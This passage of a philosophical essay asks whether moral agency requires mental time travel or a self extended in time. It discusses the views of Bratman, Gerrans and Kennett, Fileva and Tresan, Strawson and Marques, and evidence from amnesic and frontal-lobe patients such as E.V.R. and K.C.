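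Ferrero proposed that a past decision can give you a reason not to reopen the question if you are in no better position to deliberate now than you were then. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this makes your earlier self resemble an expert adviser. The proposal also doesn't fit the burrito case, since at noon you probably know better than you did at breakfast what you would enjoy for lunch.

Their own answer is that the person who decided and the person who acts are the same. The puzzle arises only if you treat your earlier self as somebody else, but somebody else couldn't have formed an intention for you to act on. They also argue that the apparently special features of acting over time have counterparts in the present. Someone who has resolved to finish a quilt for her aunt may refuse to think about an invitation to karaoke, in case she talks herself into going. A woman diving for a lost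 wedding ring may likewise refuse to think about the cold water, though she made no earlier plan to dive.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum also disagree with Bratman about shuffling. A shopper who thinks a red shirt and a blue one are equally good, and keeps changing her mind at the counter, is indecisive. But she never stops thinking the shirts are equally good, and they think a lunch break between two of the changes would make no difference. This seems right about shirts. Sartre's young man has more to lose, since he could end up helping neither his mother nor the Free French. He would then fail to achieve anything he values, but it isn't clear that he would also fail to govern himself.

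Nefsky and Tenenbaum make a good case that carrying out an intention one still has is ordinary autonomous action. They don't explain what keeps a person's commitments stable enough for long projects, which is Ferrero's main concern. Their answer also depends on the nurse being the person who decided and on her intention lasting until she acts on it, but it doesn't obviously require her to *think of* herself as that person.

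### Five levels of self-representation

An agent can last through time without representing itself as lasting, and it can represent itself in more or less detail. We can arrange the possibilities in five levels for convenience, but this order is not an established psychological scale. A diachronic self-model appears at the third level and becomes richer at the fourth and fifth.

1. *Persistence without self-representation.* A bacterium in a sugar solution moves at each moment towards the higher concentration around it. Over time it gets closer to the source, because each movement starts where the last one ended. It doesn't have to represent the source, the route or itself.

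2. *Representation of the task's future states.* A program for solving sliding-tile puzzles searches for a sequence of moves that leads from the present arrangement of tiles to the solved one. Unlike the bacterium, it can choose a move that looks like a step backwards because of what will be possible four moves later. Ferrero mentions minimal planners of this general kind, which receive their goals and beliefs from a user. The program represents the tiles, but it needn't represent who or what will move them.

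3. *Representation of itself as the one who decided and will act.* Suppose two nurses both know that somebody should call the family at seven. They represent the same future state, but if neither takes herself to be the one who will call, the family may get two calls or none. Once one of them has decided to do it, she can arrange to be near a telephone at seven and doesn't wait for the other. Bratman thinks that her intention also refers, at least implicitly, to the intention she will have later. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think she may simply keep the same intention all night. On either view, she intends to make the call herself.

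4. *Factual knowledge of its own history and commitments.* Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine someone who decides to take up tai chi, and is then knocked out by a stray baseball. She wakes up with no intention to sign up and no memory of having decided to. Suppose a friend later tells her about the decision. She can now take up the plan again, check whether it clashes with her other commitments, and consider whether she tends to make rash decisions in parks. An agent that had only its current intentions couldn't do this once an intention was lost.

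5. *Imagining its past and future from the inside.* At midnight the nurse imagines making the call. She is tired and already has her coat on, the daughter asks whether the patient was in pain, and she has no answer. So she decides to check the pain chart before she calls. She might have worked out from general knowledge that families ask about pain, but imagining the conversation brought the question to mind, and gave her some idea of how she would feel if she couldn't answer it.

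Higher levels don't always include the lower ones. The woman in the tai chi example at first knows that she made the decision but doesn't yet intend again to carry it out. Someone can also imagine a holiday in vivid detail without planning to take one.

### Which levels planning needs

The bacterium doesn't plan. The puzzle program plans in the sense that it finds means to an end, but Bratman's planners also have to settle what they themselves will do later and fit their other plans around it. The nurse's plan to call the family at seven would conflict with a plan of her own to be in the operating theatre then, but not with a colleague's plan to be there. To keep her plans consistent, she has to distinguish them from other people's, which requires the third level.

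The self-representation used in planning can be very thin. An artificial agent could keep a list of tasks and mark some of them as its own. If the list contained only its own tasks, the agent wouldn't need the mark, because it would carry out everything on the list. We could say that such an agent represents itself implicitly, or doesn't represent itself at all. It would need a more explicit self-representation once it had to divide tasks with others.

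Simple plans require little knowledge of one's history. The nurse can fetch a telephone number without remembering when or why she decided to call. But when the patient's son arrives, she has to judge whether the call still matters, and it helps to know that it was meant to spare the family worry and that she promised to make it. If she knew only that she intended to call at seven, she could carry out the plan but would have trouble telling when to reconsider it. Planning over long periods, with many commitments and changing circumstances, therefore draws on the fourth level. The planner doesn't have to remember everything, since a good diary can hold much of this knowledge.

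It is harder to show that planning requires the fifth level. Ferrero says people use both semantic and episodic memory to organise their actions over time, so that they don't have to relearn at every moment who they are, where they are and what they can do. But semantic memory alone could apparently do this, and an agent could meet the norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability without imagining anything from the inside. Imagination may still make people better planners by warning them of feelings they would otherwise overlook, or by keeping them motivated. If moral agents need mental time travel, as Gerrans and Kennett claim, the reason must be either that human planning fails without it or that moral agency requires more than planning.

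## The argument that moral agency requires a self extended in time

Gerrans and Kennett think that planning, and therefore moral agency, depends on mental time travel. They would say that when the nurse promises to call the family, she gives herself a reason she wouldn't otherwise have had. At seven in the morning, she also has a strong wish to go home. The promise can still influence her because she remembers making it and can picture the daughter waiting by the telephone.

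### The argument of 2010

When Gerrans and Kennett first argued for this in 2010, they were attacking a group of theories about moral judgement. On the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, to judge that cheating is wrong is to have a certain kind of negative emotion about cheating. Philippa Foot compared morality to etiquette, whose rules a person can know perfectly well without caring about them. Philosophers call views like Foot's *externalist* because they separate making a moral judgement from having any motivation to act on it. The two theories have little in common, but both seem to allow a being that lives entirely in the moment to make moral judgements. Gerrans and Kennett think no such being could. Fileva and Tresan set out their argument in five steps:

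1. Moral judgements are essentially normative.
2. They can be normative only for moral agents.
3. So moral judgements require moral agents.
4. Moral agency requires mental time travel.
5. So moral judgements require mental time travel.

A judgement is normative for someone, roughly, if it has authority over what she should do. The argument uses this idea to argue that only agents make moral judgements, and then argues that every moral agent needs mental time travel. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. As Fileva and Tresan point out, the first claim alone would be enough to refute Prinz and Foot, since having an emotion or knowing a rule doesn't make anything an agent.

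The claim about agency can mean two things. Gerrans and Kennett say that agency requires a capacity "to conceive of oneself as temporally extended", and explain this as inhabiting one's own past and future in memory and imagination. Fileva and Tresan object that these are different abilities. The nurse conceives of herself as lasting through time if she knows that she made a promise last night and will still be on the ward at seven. This takes the third of the five levels of self-representation, representing herself as the one who decided and will act, and the fourth, factual knowledge of her own history. Inhabiting her past and future takes the fifth, imagining them from the inside. If the 2010 argument succeeds as stated, it shows that agency requires the fifth level. But much of what makes the argument attractive supports requiring only the third and fourth, because a promise she merely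 knows about can also compete with her wish to go home.

"Agency" covers several abilities too. The nurse chooses well in the moment when she puts the penicillin aside, and she keeps a commitment when she calls at seven. If she forgets to call and the daughter complains a week later, she has to answer for a past act. Kennett and Matthews (2009), in *Mental time travel, agency, and responsibility*, had already linked mental time travel to planning and self-control, and argued that responsibility over time depends partly on psychological connections that make self-control possible. Their view is most plausible for keeping commitments. It is less clear why somebody would need mental time travel to see that she shouldn't give a patient a drug that will kill him.

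### Whether only moral agents can make moral judgements

Gerrans and Kennett call it a "radical doctrine" that a being could make moral judgements without being a moral agent. Fileva and Tresan think this view is closer to common sense. On a natural view, a moral agent must be able both to make moral judgements and to act on them, so a being with only the first ability could judge without being an agent. Their example is a person who judges perfectly well but whose will has collapsed because of depression or addiction.

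Gerrans and Kennett could reply that a depressed person is still a moral agent because she has abilities that she can't use at the moment. A clearer case would be a man who watches other people, condemns the cruel ones for the same reasons we do, and changes his mind when he learns more, but has never been able to act on any of his conclusions. An externalist would say that he makes moral judgements. Even Kennett and Fine's earlier requirement, a capacity to shape and endorse one's judgements on reflection, doesn't obviously exclude him.

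To exclude him, Gerrans and Kennett rely on the premise that moral judgements can be normative only for moral agents. Fileva and Tresan find two assumptions behind this premise, both associated with Korsgaard's kind of rationalism. The first is that moral requirements are requirements of reason. The second is that nothing can be normative for a being that has no capacity for rational agency. Gerrans and Kennett admit that the first assumption is substantial but don't defend it, and they treat the second as obvious. Their opponents accept neither. Prinz says that philosophers who hope to show that moral norms give people robust reasons "are embarking on a fool's errand", and Foot rejected the first assumption in the paper that Gerrans and Kennett criticise.

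The second assumption may seem obvious because the word "force" is ambiguous. Gerrans and Kennett say that a demand's being normative for a person means that she has reasons whose force doesn't depend on her immediate responses to what is in front of her. But a reason's force can be how much it counts or how strongly it moves someone. The nurse's promise still counts in favour of calling at seven even if she has forgotten it, just as the petrol in Bernard's glass counts against drinking it. The promise moves her only if she has it in mind. Mental time travel may well help reasons to move people, but it doesn't follow that reasons would stop counting without it.

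"Normative for" is also ambiguous, since people sometimes use it to mean "normal among". Fileva and Tresan give the example of Americans, who usually stand two to four feet from a stranger when they talk and plan their movements around this distance without noticing. Nobody thinks the distance has the kind of authority that morality is supposed to have.

The rationalist assumptions could still be true despite these objections, but they need a defence. The objections also don't show that a moral *agent* could manage without mental time travel. Even if Gerrans and Kennett were right about judgement, some of their opponents could adapt their views. Prinz could add a disposition to imagine one's past and future to his account of moral judgement and still hold that emotions are central to it. In *The Rationalist Delusion?*, Kennett and Gerrans themselves accept that quick emotional judgements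 are one input among others to moral decisions.

### Human agents and possible agents

Gerrans and Kennett support their claim about agency largely with clinical cases such as that of E.V.R., who had great difficulty making everyday decisions after frontal brain damage. Fileva and Tresan reply that even if everyone who lost mental time travel also stopped being a moral agent, we would learn only how human minds happen to work, not what moral agency is, since we seem able to conceive of agents built differently.

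They compare mental time travel to sympathy, as the philosopher Richard Boyd describes it. People usually judge how well others are doing by imagining themselves in the others' place, and the same act of imagination makes them care. So someone who doesn't care about others will probably also be bad at judging what would be good for them. Boyd, an externalist, can accept this and still hold that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. Similarly, imagining a conversation with the daughter may help the nurse see what she ought to do and make her want to do it, even if an agent could in principle do both some other way.

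In their 2019 reply, Gerrans and Kennett say they would be happy to have made a claim about real human beings. Limiting the claim in this way makes it easier to believe but weakens it as an attack on Prinz and Foot. Foot could agree that people need mental time travel to act well, much as they need sleep, without changing her account of moral judgement. The restricted claim could still help us decide whether to hold somebody to account after a brain injury, but it gives little guidance about beings whose memories work differently from ours.

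Fileva and Tresan mention the film *Memento* as an illustration of a moral agent with severely impaired mental time travel. Its hero, Leonard, can't form lasting new memories, and uses notes, photographs and tattoos to hunt the man who attacked his wife. He leaves himself a false clue, knowing that he will forget why he wrote it and will kill someone because of it. He is clearly to blame for this. But Leonard vividly remembers his life before his injury, and he can foresee what he will do when he reads the clue. So although he is a good example of a moral agent who can't form new episodic memories, he is a poor example of one who can't imagine his past or future at all.

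We can describe an agent without mental time travel as one who doesn't picture her past or future. She knows what she did yesterday the way we know what Napoleon did, except that she also knows she did it. She infers what will happen tomorrow. This description doesn't seem contradictory. That doesn't prove such an agent is possible, but anyone who says that moral agency *must* involve mental time travel needs to explain what she would be unable to do.

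### Motivation by principle

Kennett argues in *What's Required for Motivation by Principle?* (2015) that mental time travel lets us see whether a course of action is consistent with our principles, plans and understanding of ourselves. In her view, an agent who isn't bound by "any coherent principles, plans, or commitments" doesn't act as one agent over time, and falls below the threshold for accountable moral agency.

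Suppose the nurse has noticed that she checks on rude patients less often, and has resolved to treat them no worse than the others. Tonight she wants to leave a rude patient until last. To see that this would break her resolution, she has to know that she made it, and perhaps that she also left him until last on the two previous nights. If she saw each night in isolation, she could always find a reason to see another patient first.

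For Fileva and Tresan, this awareness needn't be experiential. The nurse could read in the ward's records that she saw this patient last on both nights, and draw the right conclusion without recalling her experience of either night. So if Kennett's argument succeeds, it supports requiring the fourth level of self-representation, though the third would be enough for a single plan with no history behind it.

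Some principles need even less. A person who is moved by the harm in cruelty whenever she has a chance to be cruel will act consistently for years without consulting her record. A promise is different, because the nurse couldn't find her reason to call by looking around the ward at seven. Debts, apologies and gratitude also depend on history, so an agent who knew nothing of her own past couldn't recognise much of what she owes to others, though she might see the rest clearly.

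An agent without lasting principles would probably also still be at least partly accountable. Suppose a man sincerely adopts a new moral outlook every morning. On Tuesday he decides that only strength matters, and robs an old woman who begs him to stop. By Wednesday he has become a pacifist. Nobody could rely on him to keep a promise, and he would hardly be leading a life of his own. But on Tuesday he understood that he was hurting her and could have asked whether that was a reason to stop, so it seems right to blame him for the robbery. Kennett's argument therefore explains why we trust agents who have commitments better than it explains which beings can do wrong.

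She could answer that the man isn't the kind of agent she has in mind, since he follows a principle for at least a day. An agent whose principles lasted only a few seconds might be unable to carry out a robbery, let alone think about whether to. This is a good reply, but it only supports requiring a self that extends over a short time, long enough to deliberate and act.

### The judge and her divorce

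By 2019, Gerrans and Kennett had moved the argument from rich experience to autonoetic awareness, a sense of ownership that they call "subtle and elusive". They say that the patients they discuss lack this awareness, and they compare it to familiarity, which we barely notice until it disappears. People with Capgras delusion, for example, see a spouse who looks exactly as usual but believe the spouse is an impostor.

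Gerrans and Kennett describe a judge who has lost her episodic memory and autonoetic awareness but still rules consistently. They admit that many people would call her legally competent. But they doubt that she is a full moral agent when she wakes up in Malaysia and learns of her own divorce as if somebody else had decided on it.

The difference between the two halves of the example supports the argument. A good judge should decide as any other good judge would, so it doesn't matter whose earlier ruling she is repeating. A divorce depends much more on what she wants and values. If she can't recognise those values as hers, she has no obvious way to decide whether to stay in Malaysia or fly home.

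But the judge has lost more than a feeling. If she has to ask why she is in Malaysia, she didn't have the relevant facts in mind when she woke up, even though the example says that her factual knowledge is available to her. To isolate the missing feeling, suppose instead that she has known all along what she decided and why, and has never been surprised to find herself there. She can't recall making the decision, and when she thinks about it, it doesn't feel like hers. This case is much less disturbing. Plenty of people know that they chose their first job for the money but can no longer remember making the choice, and some feel as if someone else made it.

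This second judge could also keep her commitments. Suppose she promised her former husband to sell their house by June. She knows that she promised and that promises bind the people who make them, so she can conclude that she should sell it. Similarly, a new company director honours contracts her predecessor signed without feeling that she signed them herself. The judge may find it harder to care about June than she once would have, and Gerrans and Kennett would be right to see this as a loss. She would be relying on a general respect for promises, whereas other people also feel personally involved in theirs.

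Gerrans and Kennett conclude only that an agent like the judge has *compromised* agency. They had used the same word in 2017, when they replied to Zarpentine that what matters is the ability to "feel the future". They also said then that the damage can be a matter of degree. An agent with compromised agency still has some agency, so this conclusion is weaker than the 2010 claim that a being without mental time travel isn't a moral agent at all.

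Autonoetic awareness also doesn't correspond to any one of the five levels. The patient R.B. could picture scenes from his past but felt that they weren't his, so he had much of the fifth level without autonoetic awareness. Gerrans and Kennett also want the sense of ownership to cover a person's earlier moral principles, which she might know only as facts. If their 2019 argument succeeds, it supports the view that full human agency requires the fourth level together with a feeling that the history is one's own.

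### Strawson on living without a lasting self

The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that people can live good moral lives with little sense of a lasting self. He calls someone a *Diachronic* if she naturally thinks of her self as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, and an *Episodic* if she mostly doesn't. He considers himself an Episodic. He knows plenty of facts about his past, remembers some of it from the inside, and accepts that he is the same human being who lived it. But when he thinks of himself as an inner self, he has no sense that this self was there at the time.

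Strawson argues that an Episodic's past can shape how she acts without her having to dwell on it, just as a pianist's years of practice show in her playing even if she can't remember a single lesson. Similarly, he thinks friendship shows in how someone treats a friend now, and doesn't require a habit of looking back on what the two have shared. His example is the essayist Michel de Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory and was famously devoted to his friend Étienne de La Boétie. Strawson also accepts that his own past has special moral relevance to him, because he is the human being who lived it.

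An Episodic nurse could therefore reason that she, the human being on this ward, made a promise last night and ought to keep it. If Strawson is right, the fourth level of self-representation is enough for keeping commitments and answering for past acts, even without any sense that one's inner self was present throughout.

Stokes, in *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience?*, points out that Strawson describes Episodic experience clearly but never describes Diachronic experience in comparable detail. Without that description, Strawson can't show that nothing of moral importance depends on Diachronic experience. Stokes looks for the missing description in Søren Kierkegaard's idea of "contemporaneity". *Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson relies heavily on a report of his own experience. It argues that someone truly without the Diachronic sense would probably be psychologically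 fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity.

Integrity isn't obviously a condition of moral agency, though losing it is serious. We criticise corrupt officials for lacking it and still hold them to account. A being that *couldn't* have integrity might escape that criticism, but it could still be cruel or dishonest on a given day. The reliance on self-report is a bigger problem, because Strawson may have more of a Diachronic sense than he notices. Gerrans and Kennett would expect this if autonoetic awareness is so easy to overlook. Strawson allows that an Episodic can sometimes feel that an embarrassing event she remembers really happened to the self she is now. Since he remembers some of his past from the inside, he may well have autonoetic awareness of those memories while lacking the further sense of a lasting self. So he is a better counterexample to the idea that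 moral agents must experience themselves as lasting selves than to the idea that they need mental time travel.

### Anticipation without a picture

All these arguments concern agents who can describe themselves, at least to themselves. Marques (2018), in *Does moral responsibility require mental time travel?*, considers a more basic capacity and asks only what makes a person responsible for a particular action. She starts from Fischer's answer, *guidance control*, which a person has when her action comes from a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism that is her own.

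Marques takes the idea of *implicit prospection* from Gerrans and the psychologist David Sander. In implicit prospection, information from past experience guides someone towards or away from a possible future through a feeling, without any explicit picture of that future. Marques's example is a driver who sees traffic on her favourite route home, feels slightly annoyed and at once takes the longer way. Her annoyance comes from earlier journeys when she got stuck, and it steers her away from another one without her recalling them or comparing the routes.

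Some of the evidence comes from a gambling game in which players draw cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run. Players begin to choose the better decks, and their skin shows signs of arousal before a risky draw, while they still can't describe the pattern of gains and losses. Later researchers found that players often know more than early versions of the experiment revealed, so it is uncertain how implicit this learning is. Gerrans and Sander also discuss people who can't consciously recognise faces but react emotionally to familiar ones. They suggest that such a person, choosing dinner guests from a list of names, could be guided by feelings attached to faces she wouldn't recognise. The experiments on recognition don't establish this prediction.

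Marques thinks that implicit prospection helps to explain both parts of guidance control. It makes a mechanism responsive to reasons by giving the agent a feel for what she would lose by different actions. It also helps to make the mechanism her own, because feeling herself in the planned future connects her to the plan. On this view, a manipulator who interferes with someone's brain takes away her sense that the plan is hers. Marques adds that implicit prospection is part of how typical human beings meet Fischer's requirements for responsibility, not a further requirement.

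The first half of this is more convincing than the second. Feeling that one owns a plan is different from owning it, since a skilled manipulator could presumably produce the feeling along with the plan. R.B.'s case suggests that the feeling can also be missing from memories a person acquired in the ordinary way. The driver's annoyance might be a learned reaction to the sight of traffic that involves no simulation of the future. If so, her reasons-responsiveness depends on past learning, much like that of the guide dog that stops at the edge of the platform.

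If Marques's argument succeeds, responsibility for many everyday actions depends on something like the second level of self-representation, a sensitivity to future states, accompanied by a feeling. Her point about ownership would add an implicit version of the third level, in which the agent treats the plan as hers without having to think that it is. She reserves explicit mental time travel for cases such as planning a trip to the beach next weekend. So someone could be responsible for braking too late or snapping at a patient without exercising the fifth level. This leaves open whether a being with only implicit prospection could be a moral agent, because passing Fischer's test doesn't make anyone a reason responder.

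### Answering for the past

Suppose the judge's former husband demands to know why she left him without a word. We have to settle both whether she is responsible for how she left and whether she can answer him.

The judge's responsibility may not depend on her self-model at all. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that our ordinary practices already allow an agent to be responsible for an action she didn't perform. Many philosophers count people who think and act together as parts of a collective agent, sharing responsibility for what they do together. If the nurses on a ward agree to sign for checks that nobody has done, and a patient dies on Tuesday, the nurse who signed only on Monday shares some of the responsibility. If so, even someone who considered the judge before and after her memory loss two different agents couldn't immediately conclude that the later one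 bears no responsibility. The comparison is limited, though, because the Monday nurse joined in the agreement, whereas the judge in Malaysia never had a chance to refuse what her earlier self decided.

Being able to answer for one's actions requires more. In *Undoing one's past*, de Medeiros (2018) argues that if moral agents need to imagine their futures, they equally need to imagine having acted differently in the past, and to feel regret. He notes that regret, like responsibility, doesn't usually extend to what we couldn't have avoided or what other people chose. He also draws on Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack's argument that episodic memory helps people make future decisions partly by allowing them to regret earlier ones.

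People may usually learn from their mistakes through regret, but regret doesn't always require a memory of the mistake. A nurse might learn that she gave a patient the wrong drug a year ago because she hadn't read his wristband. She doesn't remember that night, but she can still accept that she did it, explain how such errors happen, apologise, and read every wristband aloud from then on. She will probably also picture the scene and feel terrible. If she couldn't picture anything, the patient might find her apology cold and reasonably want more from her, but she would still have understood his complaint and responded to it.

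The fourth level therefore seems to be enough for answering, and other people can supply much of it by telling her what she did. She has to remember what they tell her during the conversation, and to act on what she resolves, she has to remember it afterwards. Some people with severe amnesia can do the first but not the second.

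## Evidence from amnesia, frontal brain damage and psychopathy

Most people can remember their lives, imagine the future, feel what is at stake and act on what they decide, so it is hard to tell from their behavior which of these abilities a moral agent needs. Brain injuries sometimes remove one ability and spare the rest. Patients who remain moral agents after such a loss are more informative than those who don't. If a patient lost mental time travel, the ability to remember their past and imagine their future, but was still a moral agent, that would prove that moral agency doesn't require it. A patient who lost both wouldn't prove the opposite, because the injury could have destroyed each of them separately.

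The parts of the brain most relevant here are the *hippocampus* and the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC). People need the hippocampus, a curved structure in each temporal lobe, to relive events from their past. The vmPFC lies low in the middle of the front of the brain, and damage to it disturbs emotions, decisions and social behaviour.

### Good advice and bad decisions

Gerrans and Kennett's main example, E.V.R., was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain when he was 35. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described him in 1985, found that his intelligence was still well above average. But he lost his savings in a business that others had warned him against, couldn't keep a job, and went through two divorces. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating and management and still be unable to pick one.

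Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested the patient's social knowledge. He could suggest several ways out of an awkward situation and predict how each would turn out, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults. Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* describes a patient called Elliot, who seems to be the same man. After listing many sensible options, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

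The neuropsychologist Donald Stuss described a woman with frontal damage who was having problems at work. When she sat in her supervisor's chair and played the supervisor's part, she gave sensible advice about an employee with her problems. When she returned to her own chair, she could no longer give herself that advice.

McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, review many other cases. One patient, L.G., set out from the centre of his home town to walk to work. He began on the right route, then turned off towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders of his goal kept him on course. They also quote the doctor of Phineas Gage, who survived an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848. Gage had persistently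 carried out his plans before the accident, but afterwards he kept making new ones and abandoning them almost at once.

These are different failures of planning. E.V.R. often didn't form an intention about dinner, Gage dropped his intentions too easily, and L.G. let an old habit override his. Stuss's patient fits Gerrans and Kennett's explanation best. She used her knowledge well only when the employee was somebody else, as if she couldn't imagine herself in the future she was describing.

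It is harder to draw conclusions about moral agency from these cases, because most of the failures hurt the patients themselves. A man who ruins himself in business has been imprudent, but we need more evidence to conclude that he isn't a moral agent. E.V.R.'s test answers suggest that if he had cheated a partner, he would have known it was cheating. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he seems receptive to reasons but poor at reacting to them, like the agoraphobic Fred. That could lessen his blame for some of what he did, but we could still discuss with him whether he should have done it.

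### Missing futures or missing feelings

Damasio thinks that such patients have lost the emotional signals he calls *somatic markers*. When a choice turns out badly, a person feels bad and her body reacts. The next time she considers a similar option, some of this reaction returns, often without her noticing, and steers her away before she has reasoned about it. She can then concentrate on the few options left. E.V.R. could compare restaurants as well as anyone, but presumably none of them felt better than the others, so he kept comparing. The tests of social knowledge didn't reveal this problem because he only had to produce options, not choose one and live with the result.

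Results from the gambling game that Marques draws on support Damasio. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing from the decks with large wins and even larger losses, and their skin doesn't show the usual arousal before a risky draw. They are also more likely than other people to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, such as £5 now over £15 in a week.

Gerrans and Kennett think that these patients can no longer project themselves into their own futures, and there is evidence for this too. McCormick and colleagues found only three studies that asked vmPFC patients to imagine future or fictitious events, and the patients did badly in all three. *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* also describes patients as markedly impaired at constructing plausible future events. But in another experiment, patients picked one moment from an event they had already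 chosen and described it in as much detail as other people did. The reviewers suggest that patients can picture a scene but have trouble moving on to the next one.

The damage therefore seems to disturb both imagination and feeling, and we can't tell from these patients alone which loss does the harm. In *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect*, Zarpentine also objected that Gerrans and Kennett had failed to appreciate how emotional mechanisms work over time. This objection could draw on Damasio's account, in which a somatic marker comes from earlier choices and warns a person about a later outcome. A theory that bases moral judgement on such feelings needn't be confined to the moment of judgement, though Gerrans and Kennett claimed it was.

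Gerrans and Kennett replied in 2017 that agents must "feel the future", meaning that people have to sample alternative futures emotionally as well as know about them. Someone who can't do this has less of a self to project into the future. This account describes E.V.R. well, but it also brings Gerrans and Kennett close to Damasio. They still seem to disagree with him about whether the feeling has to come with an imagined scene that includes the person, or whether a learned reaction to the option is enough. To settle this, we need to study people who can't imagine such scenes but still have the feelings.

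### What people with amnesia keep

People with damage to both hippocampi come close to this description. The table compares them with vmPFC patients, using results from the 2018 review.

| Task | After vmPFC damage | After hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Describing one moment from an imagined future event | As much detail as other people | Less detail |
| Choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later | Stronger preference for the small one | Usually the same as other people |
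| Drawing cards in the gambling game | Go on choosing risky decks, with little bodily arousal | Develop no preference, with clear bodily arousal |
| Judging someone's character after learning that he did wrong | Hardly change their opinion | Change it more than other people do |

If vmPFC patients chose recklessly because they had lost the ability to imagine the future, people with hippocampal damage should be at least as reckless. They do play the gambling game badly, but this is because they fail to learn which decks are good, and their skin still responds before they draw a card. They seem to have some feeling about what is coming without being able to picture much of it. This favours Damasio's explanation of the frontal patients. Gerrans and Kennett can still say that agents must have feelings about the future, but much of that feeling apparently doesn't depend on mental time travel as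 they first described it.

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., is the most famous person with amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and he formed almost no lasting memories of his life after that. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, described him as courteous and altruistic, with high moral standards for himself. He told her he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped other people. Nobody tested his moral decisions thoroughly, so the evidence is mainly the impressions of people who knew him. He also had few chances to betray anyone, because he lived under other people's care.

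Researchers tested K.C. more systematically. A motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was about 30, left him unable to relive any event from his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank, and compared it to being sent to find a chair in an empty room. In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) examined what he still understood about time. He knew that he could change the future but not the past, and that a murderer cannot undo the murder. He put 10 of 15 events from his life before the accident in the right order, and four of the other five were events he didn't know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he was in the lowest one per cent for living for present pleasure. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for concern about the future.

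Craver and colleagues also report K.C.'s choices between smaller amounts of money now and $100 or $2,000 after delays of up to ten years. He was willing to wait if the later reward was big enough, and the value he put on delayed money was well within the range of 18 people without amnesia. His choices didn't fit those of someone stuck in the present, who should put very little value on the later money, or of someone with no sense of time, who should always take the larger sum.

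Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested K.C. and several other patients on choices like these and on choices involving risk. They took the future into account and were normally sensitive to risk. She then gave patients cues about events in their own futures before they chose, which makes most people more willing to wait. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which such cues had no such effect on amnesic patients, probably because they couldn't picture the event. The cues did make most of Kwan's patients more willing to wait, even though they could give few details about future events.

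Perhaps these patients could imagine more than it seemed. Kwan also found that people with mild or moderate amnesia gave richer descriptions in response to specific, personal cues than to single words. Or perhaps it is enough to know that one will be at the theatre in two months, without picturing the evening. If so, factual knowledge of one's own future serves some of the functions that Gerrans and Kennett assign to mental time travel.

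Waiting for $2,000 is prudent rather than moral, and these patients only had to say which reward they would take. But to resist her wish to go home at seven, the nurse must also consider more than her immediate situation, which K.C. could apparently do.

K.C. had more trouble with regret. He said that people with regrets are "mad at themselves" and might try to put things right, but he couldn't think of any regrets of his own, or of any that his mother or Richard Nixon might have. His choices, however, may have been sensitive to regret. Most people give extra weight to an option when it is certain to pay, and one explanation is that they expect to regret gambling away a sure thing. K.C. showed the same pattern, though it could also come from simply liking certainty.

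*Morality across time* reports studies in which people's memories supplied moral content more reliably than their imagined futures did. If that is right, losing his memories may have been a greater moral loss for K.C. than losing the ability to imagine his future. But these studies are about what people usually draw on, and someone might manage without it. K.C. could not remember ever wronging anybody, yet he knew what someone who had done so might do next.

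K.C. had lost more than mental time travel. He knew many facts about his life before the accident but learned few new ones, and usually thought he was about ten years younger than he was. A nurse with his memory could read the wristband and put the penicillin aside. By seven she would have forgotten her promise to call the family. Being able to imagine the daughter's relief wouldn't help if she didn't know she had promised anything, but a note in her own handwriting might. So K.C.'s trouble with commitments is at least partly a failure of factual memory, the fourth of the five levels of self-representation.

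*Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C. as polite, cooperative and friendly, though quieter than before his accident. If he had deliberately hurt someone, he could have understood an immediate complaint about it, and it is hard to see why being unable to relive earlier events in his life would excuse him. His case is therefore strong evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that a being without mental time travel can't be a moral agent. Nobody tested how he behaved when he had something to gain by wronging people. His case also fits the weaker claim that such a person's agency is compromised, since he needed so much help to keep a plan going.

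### Dilemmas after brain damage

The most direct studies of moral judgement in these patients use invented dilemmas. In 2007, Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues compared 7 patients who had vmPFC damage with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept seriously harming someone with their own hands for a greater good, such as killing one person to save several, and they decided faster. The two groups answered the other dilemmas similarly.

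We can't conclude that the patients had become worse moral agents, because some philosophers give the same answers after years of thought. The 2018 review also reports a more troubling finding, that people with vmPFC damage tend to judge actions by their results and neglect intentions. They may therefore be too lenient towards a man who tried to poison somebody and failed. They seem to miss a kind of moral reason that most people recognise easily.

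Hippocampal damage has nearly the opposite effect on how people respond to moral dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues tested five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after brain inflammation, and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Each man read 50 short scenarios and said what he would do. In the 13 hardest, he usually had to decide whether to kill one person to save others. For example, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway.

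The healthy men said yes to 65% of these 13 scenarios and the patients to 34%. This difference was very large, nearly twice the typical spread within the groups. The groups hardly differed in the other scenarios. All five patients said, for instance, that they wouldn't leave a bleeding man by the road to save their car's upholstery. So they could follow the stories and answer sensibly, which supports Fileva and Tresan's view that at least some people with impaired mental time travel can make moral judgements.

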